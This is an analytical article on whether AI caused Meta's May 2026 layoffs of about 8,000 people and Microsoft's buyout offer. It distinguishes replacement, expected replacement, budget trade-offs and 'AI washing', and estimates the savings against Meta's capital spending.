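# Skepticism that AI caused the April 2026 Meta and Microsoft job cuts

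## What Meta and Microsoft announced, and what "caused by AI" can mean

On 23 April 2026, Meta told its employees that it would lay off about 8,000 of them. The same day, Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 7% of its US staff. Both companies were spending record sums on data centers and chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and many reporters linked this spending to the job cuts. Some skeptics argued that AI was not doing the work of the people who left. Others attributed the cuts to surplus staff hired during the 2020 to 2022 boom, ordinary cost-cutting, or the cost of the data centers themselves. Riemer (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami*, asked whether AI was "really to blame". The answer depends largely on what "to blame" means.

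Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run data centers at the largest scale. Outlook Business (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the four would likely spend around $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Such spending is capital expenditure, or capex. It buys long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and a company deducts the cost from its profit over several years. Meta (2026) reported capex of $72.2 billion for 2025 and in January forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for 2026.

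### From the March report to the May layoffs

The first public sign of the Meta cuts was a Reuters story of 13 March, *Exclusive-Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount* (2026). Citing three anonymous sources, it reported that Meta was planning to lay off 20% or more of its workforce of nearly 79,000. A 20% cut would have meant close to 16,000 people. The date and size were not final, but two of the sources said top executives had already told other senior leaders to start planning how to cut back. According to Reuters, Meta wanted to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure and prepare for the greater efficiency that workers with AI tools would bring. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the story "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches."

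On 17 April Reuters lowered its figure and added a date, reporting that Meta would cut 10% of its staff in late May and make more cuts in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026). Six days later Meta confirmed the May cut. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, wrote to employees that the company would lay off around 10% of them on 20 May and close about 6,000 open roles. She said she would normally have waited until she had more details, but the plan had leaked. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, so 10% is roughly 8,000.

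Gale's one-sentence explanation was that the cuts were part of an effort "to run the company more efficiently" and would allow Meta to "offset the other investments we're making." Business Today's *Letting go of meaningful contributors* (2026) reproduces her whole memo, which does not contain the word "AI". Wagner and Ford (2026), in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, took the "other investments" to be AI spending, and given the capex forecast it is hard to see what else Gale could mainly have meant. "Efficiently" is much vaguer. She may have meant that AI tools would let fewer people do the same work, or only that Meta wanted a smaller payroll. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more about the reasons at a staff town hall on 30 April.

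Microsoft had sent its own memo earlier on 23 April. About 8,750 of its US employees were eligible for the buyout, a figure Wagner and Ford calculated as 7% of the 125,000 people Microsoft employed in the country in June 2025.

On Monday 18 May, employees learned that Meta would move another 7,000 of them to new AI projects. The first layoff emails went out as planned that Wednesday, at 4 a.m. Singapore time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a memo that day, Zuckerberg called AI "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes" and warned that "success isn't a given", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (2026). He also wrote that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the second round that Reuters' sources had described in April. The May layoffs were Meta's largest company-wide cut since its "Year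 of Efficiency" in 2022 and 2023, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta began laying off roughly 8,000 employees* (2026).

In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) confirmed that the May layoffs had affected about 8,000 people and put the severance cost at $1.18 billion, or nearly $150,000 per person. Its headcount of 75,472 on 30 June still included those 8,000, so the drop of about 3,400 since December greatly understates the cut.

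### Where the figure of 23,000 came from

News coverage soon combined the two announcements into one total, which came from Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Plan Cuts, Buyouts That May Affect 23,000 Jobs* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta is firing 8,000 people. Microsoft is paying 8,750 to leave* (2026) lists 8,000 layoffs and 6,000 vacancies at Meta and 8,750 people eligible for buyouts at Microsoft, which add up to 22,750.

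Bloomberg was careful to write only that the plans "could affect as many as 23,000 jobs". Other outlets were less careful. Outlook Business' *AI Boom, Job Bust* (2026) had "23,000 Cuts" in its headline, and The Next Web ended its article with 23,000 positions "eliminated or abandoned in a single day".

The headline total is far too high as a count of jobs lost. Only the 8,000 were dismissals. Meta put no one out of work by closing the 6,000 open roles, because nobody held them. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, described them as jobs the company had intended to fill, so they should be counted when asking whether AI reduces hiring, but separately from dismissals. The 8,750 were people who could accept an offer to leave, and most apparently did not. Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, later told staff in the memo *The latest in our company transformation* that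 more than 30% of those eligible had chosen to take part. Thirty percent of 8,750 is about 2,600. If the true share was close to that, about 10,600 people left the two companies through the measures of 23 April, less than half the headline total.

### Four senses of "caused by AI"

The Next Web ended its account by asking whether AI does the work that the departed employees did, or whether the companies are moving money from payroll to capital spending because investors reward it. Managers may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon, and a company may cite AI for a cut it would have made anyway.

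To distinguish these, suppose a team of 100 people answers advertisers' billing questions, and the company lays off 10 of them.

The cut is a case of *replacement* if AI already does the work of those 10. For example, a chatbot may have been settling a tenth of all billing questions for several months, leaving the people who used to settle them with little to do. The best evidence would be records from before the cut showing how many questions the chatbot closed without human help and how often it got the answer wrong. Replacement also looks likely if the remaining 90 people handle the same volume in the same hours after the cut, but doubtful if a backlog builds up or the company brings in contractors to clear it. We would also expect the company to cut deepest in the teams where the software works best. General remarks by executives are much weaker evidence. Reuters quoted Zuckerberg as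 saying in January that projects which once needed big teams were now being "accomplished by a single very talented person". That may well be true of some projects at Meta, but we can infer little from it about 8,000 particular jobs.

Now suppose the chatbot is still a pilot and settles almost no questions, but the managers think it will handle a tenth of them by next spring, so they let the 10 people go now. This is *expected replacement*. The expectation often concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent would look up the disputed bill, correct it and write to the advertiser. The best support for this explanation would be planning documents, dated before the decision, in which managers derive a headcount target from a forecast of what AI will do. That is why Meta's Project OT, an internal plan of January 2026 to reorganize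 work around AI agents, matters to the debate. The explanation can hold even if the forecast turns out to be wrong, because managers can cut jobs on the basis of a mistaken forecast.

Replacement and expected replacement can both occur in one company, and the boundary between them shifts as the tools improve. In May, some Meta employees were protesting against software that tracked their mouse movements. Meta defended the software in a statement printed by The Jakarta Post, saying that models need "real examples" of how people use computers if they are to become agents for everyday tasks. Meta was still collecting such examples, so it had not finished building that kind of agent. For general office work, this is a small clue that favors expected replacement over replacement, but it has no bearing on jobs such as programming, where other tools were already in use.

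In a *budget trade-off*, the company cuts payroll because it wants to buy more chips, and the chatbot need not exist. The finance department tells every team to lower its payroll by a tenth. If each of the 10 people costs $200,000 a year, their departure frees $2 million a year. That would match the yearly charge against profit for $10 million of chips that last five years, although the company still has to find the $10 million in cash at the start. Budget papers or executives' statements that tie the payroll target to the AI budget would support this explanation. The pattern of the cuts would also help, because a finance department seeking savings looks at what people cost and has no special reason to pick the jobs that AI does well.

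Gale's phrase about offsetting investments is direct evidence for a budget trade-off at Meta. Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) likewise interpreted the layoffs as a sign that AI costs were pushing even the biggest technology companies to protect their margins. It also described layoffs as a way for such companies to appeal to investors. A company trying to appeal to investors might overstate the link between its cuts and its spending, so Gale's phrase is stronger evidence if Meta's budgets are consistent with it.

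*AI washing* means blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway. In the example, the billing team has had 10 people too many since a hiring boom, and their manager put them on a layoff list before anyone mentioned a chatbot, but the company's announcement attributes the cuts to the chatbot. A critic who alleges AI washing has to show that the company presented AI as the reason and that the cut did not depend on AI. Good evidence for the second claim would be an earlier plan for the same cut, or similar cuts at similar companies that had no AI program to pay for.

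The Next Web uses "AI-washing" more loosely, for a company that announces layoffs alongside its AI strategy and leaves investors to infer that machines are taking over, even though it has no mature system able to do so. The cut based on a pilot would meet that definition, and so would the cut to pay for chips if the company promoted its AI strategy when it announced the cut. Yet in both cases the company would have kept the 10 people if not for AI. The lack of a working system is strong evidence that AI did not replace the workers, but it does not show that AI was only an excuse.

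### Would the cut have happened without AI?

One layoff can have several of these causes. Reuters' sources named two in March, the cost of infrastructure and the efficiency of AI-assisted workers, and Gale's sentence is consistent with both. Of the 10 people cut from the billing team, the chatbot might have replaced three, the managers might have expected it to replace two more, and the finance department might have asked for the other five cuts. Often the cuts can't be divided by cause this way, because one executive weighed all the causes together and decided to cut 10 people.

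AI was a cause of a layoff if the layoff would not have happened without AI. This test applies equally to replacement, expected replacement and a budget trade-off, so it compares the company with the same company that had no chatbot, no forecast about one and no AI chips to buy. If the company would still have dismissed the same 10 people at about the same time, AI did not cause the layoff, whatever reason the company gave. AI can also cause only part of a layoff. If a company cut 10 jobs but would have cut four of them anyway, AI caused the other six cuts.

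Whether the cuts would have happened without AI depends on what "without AI" removes. A skeptic who says that AI cannot yet do the work of Meta's former employees has, at most, ruled out replacement. The data centers still had to be paid for, and the managers may still have believed the forecast. Testing the causes only one at a time can also mislead. If the finance department's demand and the forecast were each enough to eliminate the 10 jobs, removing just one would not save them, so each would look irrelevant when examined alone, even though removing both would save the jobs. It is better to remove everything related to AI first, and then ask about the separate causes.

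Nobody can rerun 2026 without AI, so in practice the test relies on comparisons and on documents from before the decision. The obvious comparison is with Meta's earlier layoffs. It laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts about four months later, so it can make cuts on this scale for reasons other than AI. But The Next Web points out that those rounds followed a collapse in the share price and a downturn in digital advertising. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue was 33% higher than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and its net income was $26.7 billion. Falling sales therefore cannot explain the 2026 layoffs, but over-hiring still could, since a company may have more staff than it needs even while its revenue grows.

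## The view that AI is an excuse for ordinary downsizing

On 16 April, a week before the two announcements, Jason Droege, who runs the AI training-data company Scale AI, told a conference in Washington that firms were "washing the layoffs". According to Semafor's *Scale's CEO says AI-related layoffs are often theater* (2026), he meant that they were using AI as an excuse for "right-sizing", or matching staff numbers to the work available. His remark is a reason to be suspicious of the Meta and Microsoft cuts, but he was talking about companies in general.

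Droege mainly argued that AI was still too unreliable for some of the most important decisions. In financial advice, for example, he said a software error might cost a customer an extra $200,000 a year in taxes, though a human adviser reviewing the work would easily spot it. He said Scale's customers often ask for automation to save money, and Scale steers them away from tasks the technology cannot yet do safely. At a conference in September 2025, he had already called it "preposterous" for business leaders to think they could "drop a model in" and start cutting jobs, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*.

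This is a good argument against leaving such tasks entirely to AI, but a weaker one against the idea that AI reduces headcount. Suppose five advisers prepare tax returns, and the firm buys software that drafts them with an occasional expensive mistake. Someone still has to check every draft, but if checking a return takes half as long as preparing one, three advisers can do the work of five. The argument also has less force in programming, where automated tests catch many errors before they do harm. How far it applies to Meta depends on which jobs Meta cut.

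Droege had little to gain by embarrassing Meta, which paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025 and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. But Scale sells a remedy for the fault he describes. In a staff memo obtained by Axios, "The Reliability Race", he wrote that reliability at the level customers need "depends on human intelligence", and that Scale's engineers provide it. He may still be right, and he probably knows more than most commentators about how AI projects fail. But he would have reason to stress AI's unreliability even if AI were improving quickly.

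Droege had also made an ordinary cut himself. In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its workforce, and Goldman (2025) reported that he blamed "excessive bureaucracy" and growing too quickly. His email, quoted by HR Grapevine (2025), said "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year." So the over-hiring behind a layoff can date from an AI boom rather than the pandemic, and it can be in a company's AI teams.

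### Andreessen's "silver bullet" and Altman's "AI washing"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more sweeping case on the 20VC podcast in March. According to *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026), he said that every large company is overstaffed, by at least 25% and in many cases by 75%, and that "now they all have the silver bullet excuse". He blamed the overstaffing on hiring after the start of the pandemic. He said AI could not be the real reason for the cuts because, until December, it was "not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting.

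Andreessen's argument about December is strongest for layoffs made in 2025. Meta announced its cuts in late April 2026, more than four months after the date he gave, so his argument does not rule out that AI replaced workers there. It does make replacement on that scale less likely, since four months is a short time to hand over the work of 8,000 people.

Andreessen's overstaffing figures are harder to use. A company overstaffed by 25% has five employees for every four it needs, so it could dismiss a fifth of them. At 75%, it could dismiss three in seven. Meta's 10% cut is well below both, as most layoffs would be, so it isn't evidence for or against his claim. Angelo quotes no data behind the figures. Andreessen also accepted that AI was taking over much of most programmers' work. He expects employers to respond by giving them more to do. Some will, but an employer with a fixed list of projects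 might prefer to keep fewer programmers, and AI would then be a real cause of the layoffs.

Writers on both sides of the debate credit the phrase "AI washing" to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He used it on 19 February 2026, in an interview with CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was "some AI washing", in which people blame AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do", and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He did not know the proportions, but he expected the effect of AI on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

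Later accounts tend to keep only the first half of Altman's remark. For example, *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, a May 2026 paper on how social media users discuss these layoffs, cites him for the claim that technology executives "frequently" use AI as cover. Altman didn't estimate how often this happens or name any company, and he made the remark two months before the Meta and Microsoft announcements. The remark also suits a company that sells AI, because it plays down AI's blame for today's layoffs while promising that the technology will soon be able to do much more.

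### Riemer and Peter's three readings

Unlike these executives, Riemer and co-author Sandra Peter, both of the University of Sydney, wrote specifically about the April cuts. They describe three ways to interpret the cuts, each based on a different idea of what AI is.

Riemer and Peter reject the reading that AI is an emerging superintelligence and the layoffs are an early sign that it will take over white-collar work. They agree that AI is having a real effect on software engineering, where tasks are well defined and success is easy to verify, but they point out that most professional work is much messier. If AI is instead mostly hype, companies that hired too freely in the pandemic are using it as an excuse for layoffs. If it is a useful tool that nobody has quite learned to use, executives may be cutting staff to create pressure, expecting the remaining employees to produce as much as before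 and to work out for themselves how AI can help.

Riemer and Peter find the last reading the most convincing, though they suspect the full answer is "a bit of everything". In this reading, a company cuts staff to push the remaining employees into using AI. This differs from AI washing because the company would not have made the cut without AI. It is a form of expected replacement in which managers use the layoff to make their forecast come true.

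In support, they cite Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's claim that AI has made the company's engineers 10% faster. They think this could be consistent with cuts of 7% to 10% at most of the companies they discuss. This works for engineers, since a team that is 10% faster can produce the same amount with about 9% fewer people. But faster engineers are little evidence that a company needs fewer recruiters or lawyers, and Microsoft's 7% was the share of US staff eligible for the buyout, not the share who left.

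Riemer and Peter also suggest that Meta "may just be repackaging earlier failures as AI-driven productivity gains", though they admit that they do not know which jobs it cut. In March, Meta announced that it would close Horizon Worlds, its platform for the metaverse (shared virtual worlds that people can visit with headsets), by June. Reality Labs, the division that developed it, had 15,000 employees in January.

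A breakdown of Meta's layoffs by division would help settle whether the failure of the metaverse was a major cause. Reality Labs had about a fifth of Meta's staff, so its proportionate share of the 8,000 layoffs would be roughly 1,500. A loss of 4,000 people there would support that explanation, while a loss of 1,500 would give it little support. Even a large number would not explain why Meta dismissed those people instead of moving them to AI projects, as it did with 7,000 other employees in May.

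### Why a company might prefer to blame AI

A company with more people than it needs could say so, as Droege did, but its executives would then have to admit that they had hired badly. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to avoid that admission, according to Fortune (2026). Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, told the magazine that blaming AI also spares companies from telling investors how badly they have coped with tariffs, lower immigration and uncertain policy. Tamas Hevizi, an executive at the software company Tungsten Automation, told Quartz that the appeal of blaming AI is a "future-oriented narrative about innovation".

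The pressure to justify AI spending fits Meta better than Gimbel's explanation does, because Meta's revenue was growing by a third and it had no bad quarter to explain away. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, argues in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that managers who have invested heavily in AI need to show a return, and that cutting headcount is a quick way to do so. On this account, a company spending more than $100 billion a year would have a strong motive to present a smaller payroll as a benefit of AI, even if it had too many employees to begin with.

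Employers attributed 55,000 US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts they reported, according to the Oxford Economics research. But Gartner's *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that less than 1% of layoffs in 2025 resulted directly from productivity gains due to AI. The two figures may not cover the same layoffs. If they are roughly comparable, AI did not replace the workers in most of the cuts that employers blamed on it. Some of these cuts were budget trade-offs rather than AI washing. Alexandra Earl, a Gartner analyst, says that many companies are "slashing jobs in favor of AI investments".

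Blaming AI also has drawbacks, and an executive who worries about morale has a reason to leave it out of a layoff memo. Ma and his colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive. Ma concludes that layoffs attributed to AI damage the productivity that AI was supposed to bring, although employees at unproductive companies may simply be unhappier.

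### Whether investors reward the explanation

The usual evidence that investors reward companies for blaming layoffs on AI is Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey. At the end of February, Dorsey announced that Block would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. He gave AI as the reason, writing that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (quoted in Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day and were still up more than 16% during trading, according to Shetti and Saini of Reuters.

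But investors had other reasons to buy. Block raised its 2026 forecast for gross profit growth to 18% at the same time, Fortune (2026) reported. Analysts at the bank Truist thought the shares were probably rising on hopes of higher profit margins, according to Saini and Basil. Dismissing two-fifths of the staff raises margins whatever the reason, provided that sales hold up. Isolating the effect of the AI explanation on the share price would require a comparable company that made the same cut and issued the same forecast but blamed over-hiring. Dorsey conceded that over-hiring was behind some of the cuts, and within days Bloomberg Government's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described deep cynicism about his explanation.

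The fall in Meta's and Microsoft's shares on 23 April is weak evidence against the incentive, because software shares were already falling before the market opened. Results from IBM and ServiceNow had revived fears that AI would disrupt the industry, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slide as IBM, ServiceNow results reignite AI disruption fears* (2026). At 10 a.m. in New York, Microsoft was down 3.45%, which Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) attributed to those results. Microsoft was doing better than its industry, as a fund that tracks software companies was down 5.36%. The wider market fell much less, with the S&P 500 closing 0.4% lower, according to PWS.

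Meta's fall is also hard to interpret because Reuters had reported the 10% cut six days earlier and, in March, the possibility of a 20% cut, so investors had already had time to react. Some may have been hoping for the larger cut.

CNBC followed 23 large US companies that had explicitly linked layoffs to AI, and found that by 15 May the shares of 13 of them were lower than on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors have turned against such layoffs, which is how Briefs presented the count when reporting it. A fair coin tossed 23 times will land heads at least 13 times in about one run out of three. The average fall of around 25% leaves out the 10 other companies. It also reflects everything that happened to the 13 after their announcements, a period of more than eight months for Salesforce, a software company that cut 4,000 jobs in September 2025.

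Ma and his colleagues studied how share prices responded to hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs at US public companies over five years. The average return on the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half had returns that were negative or close to zero. Ma treats Block as an exception.

This is decent evidence that companies cannot count on a jump like Block's, but blaming AI could still help them. If investors would have sold the shares of a company that admitted to over-hiring, an AI explanation that leaves the price unchanged has prevented a fall. Ma's average cannot be used to test for this benefit because it does not compare AI layoffs with similar layoffs that companies explained differently.

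Executives also act on how they expect investors to react, and in late February they had Block as an example. Block's success could have influenced how Meta presented its cuts in April, but it cannot have given Meta the idea of reorganizing around AI, because Project OT dates from January.

### Blaming AI without saying so

A more basic problem with the charge of AI washing is that neither Meta nor Microsoft said in its memo of 23 April that AI was doing the work of the people who would leave, so there is no such claim to check. Other executives have been much more direct. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said that he "needs less heads" after cutting 4,000 customer support jobs as AI took over some of the work, according to Fortune (2026). An outsider with access to Salesforce's support records could check that claim.

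The best reply is that a company can benefit from an AI explanation that other people supply. Riemer and Peter wrote at the time that Meta, Microsoft and several others were "each evoking AI without outright blaming it". *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* includes a similar argument, that presenting cuts as part of an AI investment strategy is enough to signal to investors that a company is controlling its costs.

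Meta had given journalists many reasons to link its cuts to AI, including its record capex forecast and Zuckerberg's remarks about AI. By June the link was routine, and the full headline of Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 Layoffs Tracker*, listed Meta first among the companies leading "AI-Driven Job Cuts". For a company that wants an excuse, letting journalists make the link is safer than Dorsey's approach, because nobody can later ask the company to show which jobs the software took over.

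The reply is plausible but easy to take too far. All the hyperscalers talk about AI constantly. If talking about AI and cutting jobs within the same few months were enough to count as AI washing, every layoff at these companies would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish companies that mislead people. Critics need some sign that Meta wanted its audience to wrongly conclude that AI caused the cuts, such as executives encouraging that conclusion in conversations with investors.

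Gale's one stated reason, offsetting Meta's other investments, also poses a problem for this view because it suggests a budget trade-off. A critic who says AI was only an excuse has to argue that Meta would have cut about as many jobs without its AI spending, and neither Droege's doubts about reliability nor Andreessen's point about December supports that claim.

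## The view that Meta cut jobs to pay for AI infrastructure

At the town hall on 30 April, a week after Gale's memo, Zuckerberg told employees much more plainly that the layoffs were a budget trade-off. He said Meta had "two major cost centers", "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things". He said investing more in one left less capital for the other, so "we do need to take down the size of the company somewhat." Reuters heard the session, and Hiru News carried the Reuters report.

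Zuckerberg also rejected the main alternative explanation, saying that getting staff to use AI tools and work more efficiently "is not the thing that's driving layoffs" and that the cuts had nothing to do with Meta's new "AI native" teams or its work on agents. Project OT is a reason to doubt this denial. He also hedged, adding that "we'll see how all this stuff trends" and that he had no "crystal ball plan" for the next three years. He thus left open the possibility that Meta would replace workers with AI later, but he did not retract what he said about the May layoffs.

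Zuckerberg had an obvious motive for the denial. Many employees were angry about the layoffs and about the software that tracked their mouse movements to train agents, so it would have been a bad time to tell them that agents were taking their jobs. His explanation that Meta was cutting jobs to pay for chips is easier to believe, because it hardly flatters the company. Reuters' sources had also named infrastructure costs as a reason in March, so he didn't invent the explanation after the fact.

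Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, had given investors a similar account the day before. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she said a leaner company would move faster "while also helping to offset the substantial investments we're making". Any company might want to move faster, with or without AI. Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist, then asked how much of the 10% cut was due to efficiencies from AI and how much to "the need to stay fit". Li gave no split. She said that Meta did not know what its best size would be, that AI tools were increasing its engineers' output, and that it leaned toward using them to build more products.

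That preference somewhat supports Zuckerberg's denial, because a company that wants more products has less reason to lay off the people who build them. But Li did not rule out AI efficiencies as a cause when Squali gave her an easy opportunity to do so.

On the same call, Li raised Meta's 2026 capex forecast from January's $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. She attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data centers for future years. Zuckerberg singled out memory chip prices. This increase cannot have prompted the layoffs by itself, because Meta had been planning them since at least March. The January forecast matters more because even its lower end was $43 billion above what Meta spent in 2025.

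### How much the layoffs save

Meta has not published the savings it expects, so any estimate needs an assumption about what a job costs. The table compares $135 billion, the midpoint of Meta's April capex forecast, with the savings if each job costs between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, including salary, stock and benefits.

| Jobs | Yearly saving | Share of $135 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 layoffs | $2.4–4.0 billion | 1.8–3.0% |
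| 6,000 unfilled roles | $1.8–3.0 billion | 1.3–2.2% |
| Both | $4.2–7.0 billion | 3.1–5.2% |

Laying off 8,000 people lowers Meta's current payroll, while closing 6,000 open roles only keeps it from growing. Closing the roles saves nothing if Meta would have struggled to fill them or would have dropped them anyway. The safer estimate therefore counts only the savings from the layoffs, which equal 2% to 3% of capex.

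Meta's accounts give a little support to the assumed cost of $300,000 to $500,000 per job. Meta recorded $20.4 billion in stock-based pay in 2025, or about $259,000 for each of its 78,865 employees. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Meta Pays Employees* (2026) found that most of the salaries in Meta's 2025 work-visa data were between $150,000 and $250,000. Adding the two gives about $410,000 to $510,000 per person, before bonuses and benefits. However, a small number of AI researchers with very large stock awards raise the average, and visa holders are probably better paid than many of the people Meta laid off. The assumed range still looks reasonable, and even a cost of $600,000 per job would put the saving at only 3.6% of capex.

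The layoffs saved much less in 2026. If Meta stopped paying all 8,000 people at the start of June, it would save seven months of their cost, or $1.4–2.3 billion. Subtracting the $1.18 billion in severance leaves between $0.2 billion and $1.2 billion, which is less than 1% of the year's capex. If the layoffs were meant to help pay for AI, most of the savings would come in 2027 and later.

### Cash, depreciation and free cash flow

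The payroll saving looks smaller when compared with capex than it does in Meta's profit figures. Meta pays for a server up front but spreads the charge against profit over several years (depreciation), while most pay reduces profit in the year the employee earns it.

If Meta spent all of the $10 billion that Li added to the capex forecast on equipment that lasts five years, it would pay the full amount in cash at the start, and 8,000 layoffs would cover at most 40% of that in their first full year. But depreciation on the equipment would reduce profit by only $2 billion a year. The layoffs would save at least $2.4 billion a year, which would more than offset that reduction.

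Meta's results show the same gap. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported capex of $31.1 billion but only $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization (a similar charge for intangible assets). At that rate the charge would be about $25 billion a year, and the layoffs would offset 9% to 16% of it. This share is much larger than 2% to 3%, but it will shrink because each year's purchases add to depreciation, while the saving from one round of layoffs stays about the same. In the first half of 2026, depreciation and amortization were $4.1 billion higher than a year earlier, which is more than the layoffs would save in a full year.

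Investors who worry about whether Meta can pay its bills look at its free cash flow. Meta (2026) calculates this as cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment and principal payments on finance leases, which work much like loans to buy equipment. Unlike profit, free cash flow falls by the full price of a data center as Meta pays for it.

Meta's free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $12.4 billion, four times what analysts had expected, but S&P Global (2026) attributed this largely to the timing of AI spending. It fell to $784 million in the second quarter. In the third it was negative $2.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), so Meta's operations no longer generated enough cash to cover its investment.

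When the layoffs were announced, Axios reported that Meta's free cash flow was expected to fall by 83%. If that forecast covered the whole year, it implied free cash flow of about $7.4 billion, so savings of a few billion dollars would be large by comparison.

But the layoffs raise free cash flow less than they raise profit, because about half the cost of an average Meta employee is stock, which does not reduce free cash flow. (Meta does spend cash on taxes when employees receive the shares, $18.4 billion in 2025, but its free cash flow figure excludes this.) At $150,000 to $250,000 in salary per person, 8,000 layoffs add $1.2–2.0 billion a year to free cash flow. That is 16% to 27% of the $7.4 billion, but only about 1% of capex.

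### Was Meta forced to choose?

Tom's Hardware's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs* (2026) objects that Meta did not need to cut jobs for financial reasons, since its revenue and profit had just risen sharply. The profit figure is somewhat misleading because first-quarter net income included an $8 billion tax benefit. Without it, net income would have been $18.7 billion, up about 13% from a year earlier instead of 61%. The objection is still correct. Meta also had $81 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, enough to pay the 8,000 people for at least 20 years.

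Meta also had other ways to find the money, and it used some of them on a far larger scale than the job cuts. It spent $26.3 billion buying back its own shares in 2025 but bought none from October 2025 through June 2026. Buybacks at the 2025 rate would have cost between six and eleven times as much per year as the 8,000 jobs. Meta borrowed $29.9 billion in late 2025 and another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so borrowing $4 billion more would have made little difference. Reality Labs lost $19.2 billion in 2025, and *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta said only in October that it would move some of that division's investment to AI.

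Taken literally, Zuckerberg's remark about having less capital for people is wrong, because Meta could have paid for both its staff and its AI infrastructure. But the layoffs were still a budget trade-off if Meta chose to pay for the infrastructure by cutting staff, and profitable companies often make such trade-offs. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) likewise describes the layoffs as a choice between two kinds of expense by a company that could afford its staff.

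Meta's own financial targets also left it less room to spend than its bank balance suggests. In January it forecast total expenses of $162–169 billion for 2026 and promised a higher operating income than in 2025. Li repeated both in April, even though she raised the capex forecast. If managers treat the expense forecast as a ceiling, every extra dollar of depreciation leaves a dollar less for pay. This is probably the most charitable reading of the phrase "two major cost centers". It is hard to confirm from the forecasts, though, because the expense range spans $7 billion, which is more than the layoffs would save.

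Payroll may also have been easier to cut than infrastructure spending. Li said Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter because of multiyear cloud deals and equipment purchase agreements. She noted that Meta can slow some of its construction. However, it can lay people off within a few months, while it cannot simply cancel a contract to save money this year.

Meta was not spending less on people overall, which is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's account. Stock-based pay was 45% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier and 58% higher in the second. Li attributed the growth in employee compensation mainly to technical hires, particularly AI talent. The increase in stock-based pay alone was $4.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the layoffs save in a year. So Meta was shifting money from some employees to others as well as from employees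 to chips. This is still a budget trade-off, because AI researchers are part of AI spending, but describing it as "compute" against "people" is too simple.

Tom's Hardware also doubts that cutting jobs to pay for AI infrastructure is a good trade. It cites Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that computing already costs more than the employees on his team. If so, Meta may be giving up useful employees for machines that bring in less money. The layoffs would then be a mistake, but Meta could still have made them to buy more chips.

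### Why cut jobs for such a small saving?

Dismissing 8,000 people would have been a painful way for Meta to fund data centers, since it would raise only 2% or 3% of the money. In the third quarter, a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health cost Meta $9.89 billion, at least twice what the layoffs save in a year. Meta paid for it without giving up its capital spending plans.

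One reply is that the layoffs protect the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Meta's revenue for 2026 should be around $256 billion, if its own forecast for the fourth quarter is right, so a full year of savings would add 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points to the margin. In the second quarter the margin fell to 31%, from 43% a year earlier. Without the severance and a legal charge, it would have fallen roughly six points, to about 37%. The layoffs would recover 15% to 25% of that smaller fall. This is modest, but finance departments often look for savings of this size, and Meta was making others. For example, it reduced employees' stock awards, according to People Matters.

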